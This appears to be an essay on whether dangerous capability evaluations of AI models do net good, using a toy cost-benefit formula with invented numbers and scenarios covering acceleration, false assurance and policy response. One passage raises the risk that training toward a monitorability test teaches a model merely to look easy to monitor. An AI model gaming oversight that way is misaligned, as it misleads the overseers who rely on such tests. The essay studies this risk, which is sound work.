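In *Is benchmarking AI capabilities positive EV?*, posted on another forum in February, Charlie_Guthmann (2026) asked the same question and added a benefit that Cotra's invitation hadn't mentioned, that an international treaty on AI would need ways to verify what each side's models can do. The replies were more pessimistic than the answers to Cotra's survey. One person thought benchmarks probably did more harm than good unless they led to a slowdown or a change in policy, and doubted that any result would ever cause alarm. A few replies can't be compared with a survey, but Cotra might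 get a different answer if she asked the same 47 people again.

### A simple expression for the net effect

Christiano's ratio compares the benefits of information with the harm from acceleration. Soares was worried about something else, that evaluations would reassure people when they shouldn't. A simple expression can include both:

net effect = pB − A − F

Here *p* is the chance that the result changes a decision, *B* is the harm that the new decision avoids, *A* is the harm from acceleration and *F* is the harm from false assurance. The expression compares running and publishing an evaluation with doing neither. It leaves out accidents during the test.

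All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having some dangerous ability, and the harm would be 100 units if it did and nobody took extra precautions. The evaluators miss the ability 40% of the time, so there is a 12% chance that they find a real danger and an 8% chance that they miss one. If people act on half of the dangers the evaluators find, and their action prevents the harm, then *p* is 6% and *pB* is 6 units. In a quarter of the cases where the evaluators miss the danger, the reassuring result leads someone to drop a precaution that would have worked. That makes *F* 2 units. If acceleration costs 1 unit, the result is

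net effect = 6 − 1 − 2 = 3

The evaluation breaks even when

p = (A + F) / B = (1 + 2) / 100 = 3%

Since the evaluators find a real danger 12% of the time, people have to act on at least a quarter of those findings for the evaluation to do more good than harm.

The benefit in this example is 6 times the cost of acceleration, which is within Christiano's range. But it is only twice the total cost once false assurance is included. More generally, if the benefit is *R* times the cost of acceleration, the net effect is positive only if

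F < (R − 1)A

With Christiano's ratio of 5, an evaluation is worthwhile as long as false assurance does less than four times as much harm as acceleration. With his ratio of 10, the limit is nine times. The less harm acceleration does, the less harm from false assurance is needed to outweigh the benefits. A bioweapons test may cause hardly any acceleration, but it could still do harm on balance if companies use it to justify releasing models whose capabilities it didn't measure accurately.

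The thoroughness of the test matters at least as much as any of these factors. If the evaluators have less time and miss the ability in 80% of cases, the benefit falls to 2 units and the harm from false assurance rises to 4. The net effect drops from 3 to −3, even though the test is no more useful to rivals or investors than before.

### What moves the sign

Acceleration does almost no harm if rivals and investors already know what the result shows. In the example, the net effect then rises to 4. If the result surprises them and acceleration does 5 units of harm, the net effect falls to −1. Publication has a benefit only if someone who can respond to the danger learns something from it. If nobody learns anything new, a company can still use the result as a credential, so the net effect is −2. Publication is most useful when officials and defenders know much less than rivals do.

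Rivals can also learn from a result that a research method works. One participant in a later discussion thought OpenAI's published scores on two hard public benchmarks had shown them this. The scores suggested that letting a model reason for longer before it answers was a good direction, and the participant expected doubters at other companies to change their plans. Those were general capability benchmarks, but a dangerous capability evaluation that compares two training methods could have the same effect.

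*A* can be larger or even negative, depending on how the race is going. In a decisive race, knowing each other's scores may lead close rivals to cut safety precautions but make distant ones more careful. If this extra care outweighs the acceleration and *A* becomes −1, the net effect in the example is 5. When a lead matters very little, both sides in Emery-Xu and colleagues' race model take full precautions whatever they know, so publication makes no difference.

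Capability thresholds help if they make people more likely to act. If people act on 90% of the dangers evaluators find, the net effect rises to 7.8, and if they act on only 10%, it falls to −1.8. Developers sometimes slow down voluntarily. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* reports that Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks in 2026, and that OpenAI held a similar two-week pause. But an outsider deciding whether to publish can't count on developers to do this.

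A binding threshold can also give a company permission to release anything that stays below it. Suppose a law raises the response rate to 90%, but also doubles the share of missed dangers that lead someone to drop a precaution, from a quarter to half. The net effect is still 5.8 with the original test, but with the rushed one it is −5.4, worse than the −3 without the law. The quality of the tests should therefore matter a lot to legislators who want thresholds to bind.

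Evaluators would benefit from knowing in advance how likely officials are to respond to a result. In a forum discussion about whether capability benchmarks count as safety work, one participant suggested asking politicians and their staff which result would change their minds. Another doubted that officials could predict this well. Asking could still be useful, because an official who can't name any such result is unlikely to have a plan for acting on one.

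Acceleration is likely to do more harm if customers want the skill, but mainly when the test can grade work that developers couldn't grade before. Evaluators can also pick skills they would be glad to see developers improve. In *Measuring is not enough anymore*, a contributor to METR's tasks has second thoughts about the time horizon and prefers tests of how easily people can monitor a model. If a developer trains toward such a test, *A* might be negative. But the training might also teach the model to look easy to monitor, which would increase false assurance.

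The effect of timing is less clear. If dangerous AI is many years away, there is time to regain Christiano's half day and for evaluators to improve their tests. If it is close, a day lost now may never be regained, so acceleration does more harm. A good warning is also more valuable, provided that people still have time to act on it. If the danger is so close that acceleration does twice as much harm and half of the responses come too late, the net effect in the example is −1. One of Christiano's readers pointed out that his argument assumes the next large improvement in AI won't be the catastrophic one.

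### Four scenarios

The table combines these conditions in four invented scenarios, each with the same 20% chance of a dangerous ability and the same 100 units of harm as before. The fourth column shows how often a missed danger leads someone to drop a precaution that would have worked. The last column shows the share of detected dangers that people would have to act on for the evaluation to break even.

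| Scenario | Dangers missed | Findings acted on | Misses that cost a precaution | Acceleration | Net effect | Needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapons test reported to a government that can require safeguards | 40% | 80% | 25% | 0.1 | 7.5 | 18% |
| Published programming score for a model already on sale | 40% | 10% | 10% | 0.5 | −0.1 | 11% |
| Published score for an unreleased model, on a skill that close rivals want | 40% | 50% | 25% | 6 | −2 | 67% |
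| Rushed test that a developer uses to justify a release | 80% | 50% | 50% | 0.1 | −6.1 | Over 100% |

The programming score does almost no good or harm, because people rarely act on it and rivals could have measured the skill themselves. The same is probably true of many routine tests.

The unreleased model is the hardest case because the same announcement is valuable to both defenders and rivals. If people act on 80% of the findings instead of half, the net effect becomes 1.6. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview resembles this scenario, except that Anthropic arranged much of the response itself by restricting the model and giving defenders access. Rivals also probably learned less from the announcement than this scenario assumes, since they were already working on programming.

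In the last scenario, the harm from dangers that evaluators miss outweighs any benefit from responding to those they find. The evaluation does this harm while causing almost no acceleration, so keeping the score secret from rivals wouldn't help. Giving evaluators more time would help, and so would a rule against citing the test as proof of safety.

### What "robustly positive" could mean

People who defend evaluations often say that the case for them doesn't depend on any one view of AI. This could mean that evaluations do more good than harm on every plausible view, on most plausible views, or on average after weighting each view. Evaluations could meet one of these standards and fail another.

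In an invented example, three people judge the same published evaluation. An optimist thinks it does 6 units of good, 1 unit of harm through acceleration and none through false assurance, for a net effect of 5. Someone with Conjecture's worries agrees about the good but expects 8 units of harm from acceleration, for a net effect of −2. Someone with Soares's worries expects no useful response, 1 unit of harm from acceleration and 2 from false assurance, for a net effect of −3. The evaluation fails the strictest standard and does net harm on two of the three views. If all three views are equally likely to be right, the average effect is zero. If the optimist has a 50% chance of being right and the others have 25% each, the average is 1.25.

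Counting views is a poor method because anyone can change the result by splitting one view into two slightly different versions. Weighted averages avoid that problem, but people choose the weights largely by intuition.

Few evaluations would meet the strictest standard. Even a private test fails it if the race model is among the plausible views, because in that model no situation is safer than one where nobody knows anyone's capability. The bioweapons test in the first scenario comes close to meeting the standard, because a developer gains little by training toward it and can use the result to choose safeguards. But someone with Soares's worries could still expect it to reassure people too much.

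Christiano argued mainly that people should decide by their best estimates of the costs and benefits. He rejected the idea that keeping quiet was the safe default, because limiting what the public knows could also lead to catastrophe. Conjecture wanted a stricter standard. It argued that the case for advancing AI should be "overwhelming", because people have strong incentives to find reasons for doing so and any group can act alone. A critic replied that safety researchers mostly face the opposite pressure, since their colleagues disapprove of work that advances AI.

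Christiano also claimed that the importance of capability information is "pretty robust across worldviews". As an example, he noted that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, tells stories of disaster in which people wildly underestimate their models. Yet Christiano expected Yudkowsky to oppose sharing the information. The two could therefore agree that understanding capabilities is valuable and still disagree about whether publishing the information does more good than harm.

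Promises to act when a model reaches a capability threshold meet this standard better than publication does. Open Philanthropy pointed out that such promises suit people with a range of beliefs about AI progress. Someone who thinks a danger is decades away gives up very little by promising to act if a test finds it. But the promise depends on the test being accurate, which is why Open Philanthropy also wanted better evaluations.

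So anyone who thinks the results have a reasonable chance of changing decisions can expect dangerous capability evaluations to do good on average, but the general case mostly doesn't support a stronger claim. Particular evaluations can do much better or worse than average.

### Why the long-run effect may stay unclear

Even a much better estimate of an evaluation's effects over the next few years might not settle whether the evaluation does good in the long run. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about the distant effects of an action. In simple cluelessness, nobody has any reason to expect the unknown effects to favour one choice over another. If an evaluator stays late to finish a test, she may miss a train and meet someone new, and different children may be born. This could change history, but the change is as likely to be good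 as bad, so she can reasonably ignore the possibility.

Complex cluelessness is harder to deal with. It arises when someone has reasons to expect one choice to have systematically better long-run effects, other reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Publishing a dangerous capability evaluation fits this description. It may lead a government to build up expertise before more dangerous models arrive, but it may also bring more money into AI or persuade that government to build cyberweapons. These effects don't cancel out like those of the missed train, because each has an identifiable cause and could be much larger than the others.

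Greaves suggests that a person in this position may not have one definite set of probabilities. A range may be more honest. If we can say only that people will act on between 10% and 60% of the dangers found, the net effect in the main example lies between −1.8 and 4.2. More arithmetic doesn't help, because whether the effect is positive or negative depends on a number that nobody has good grounds for choosing.

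Christiano's partial answer was to concentrate on the next few years, since he expected the effects of current decisions to fade after that. A warning about one model becomes less useful once the next model arrives. But some effects may last, such as a law passed because of the warning, or a few weeks of preparation lost because dangerous AI arrives sooner.

Even if evaluators can't tell whether testing does good overall, they can still choose between two versions of the same test. Evaluators who have three weeks with a model instead of three days are less likely to miss a danger, which addresses part of Soares's worry. The extra time also gives rivals little that would add to Conjecture's worry.
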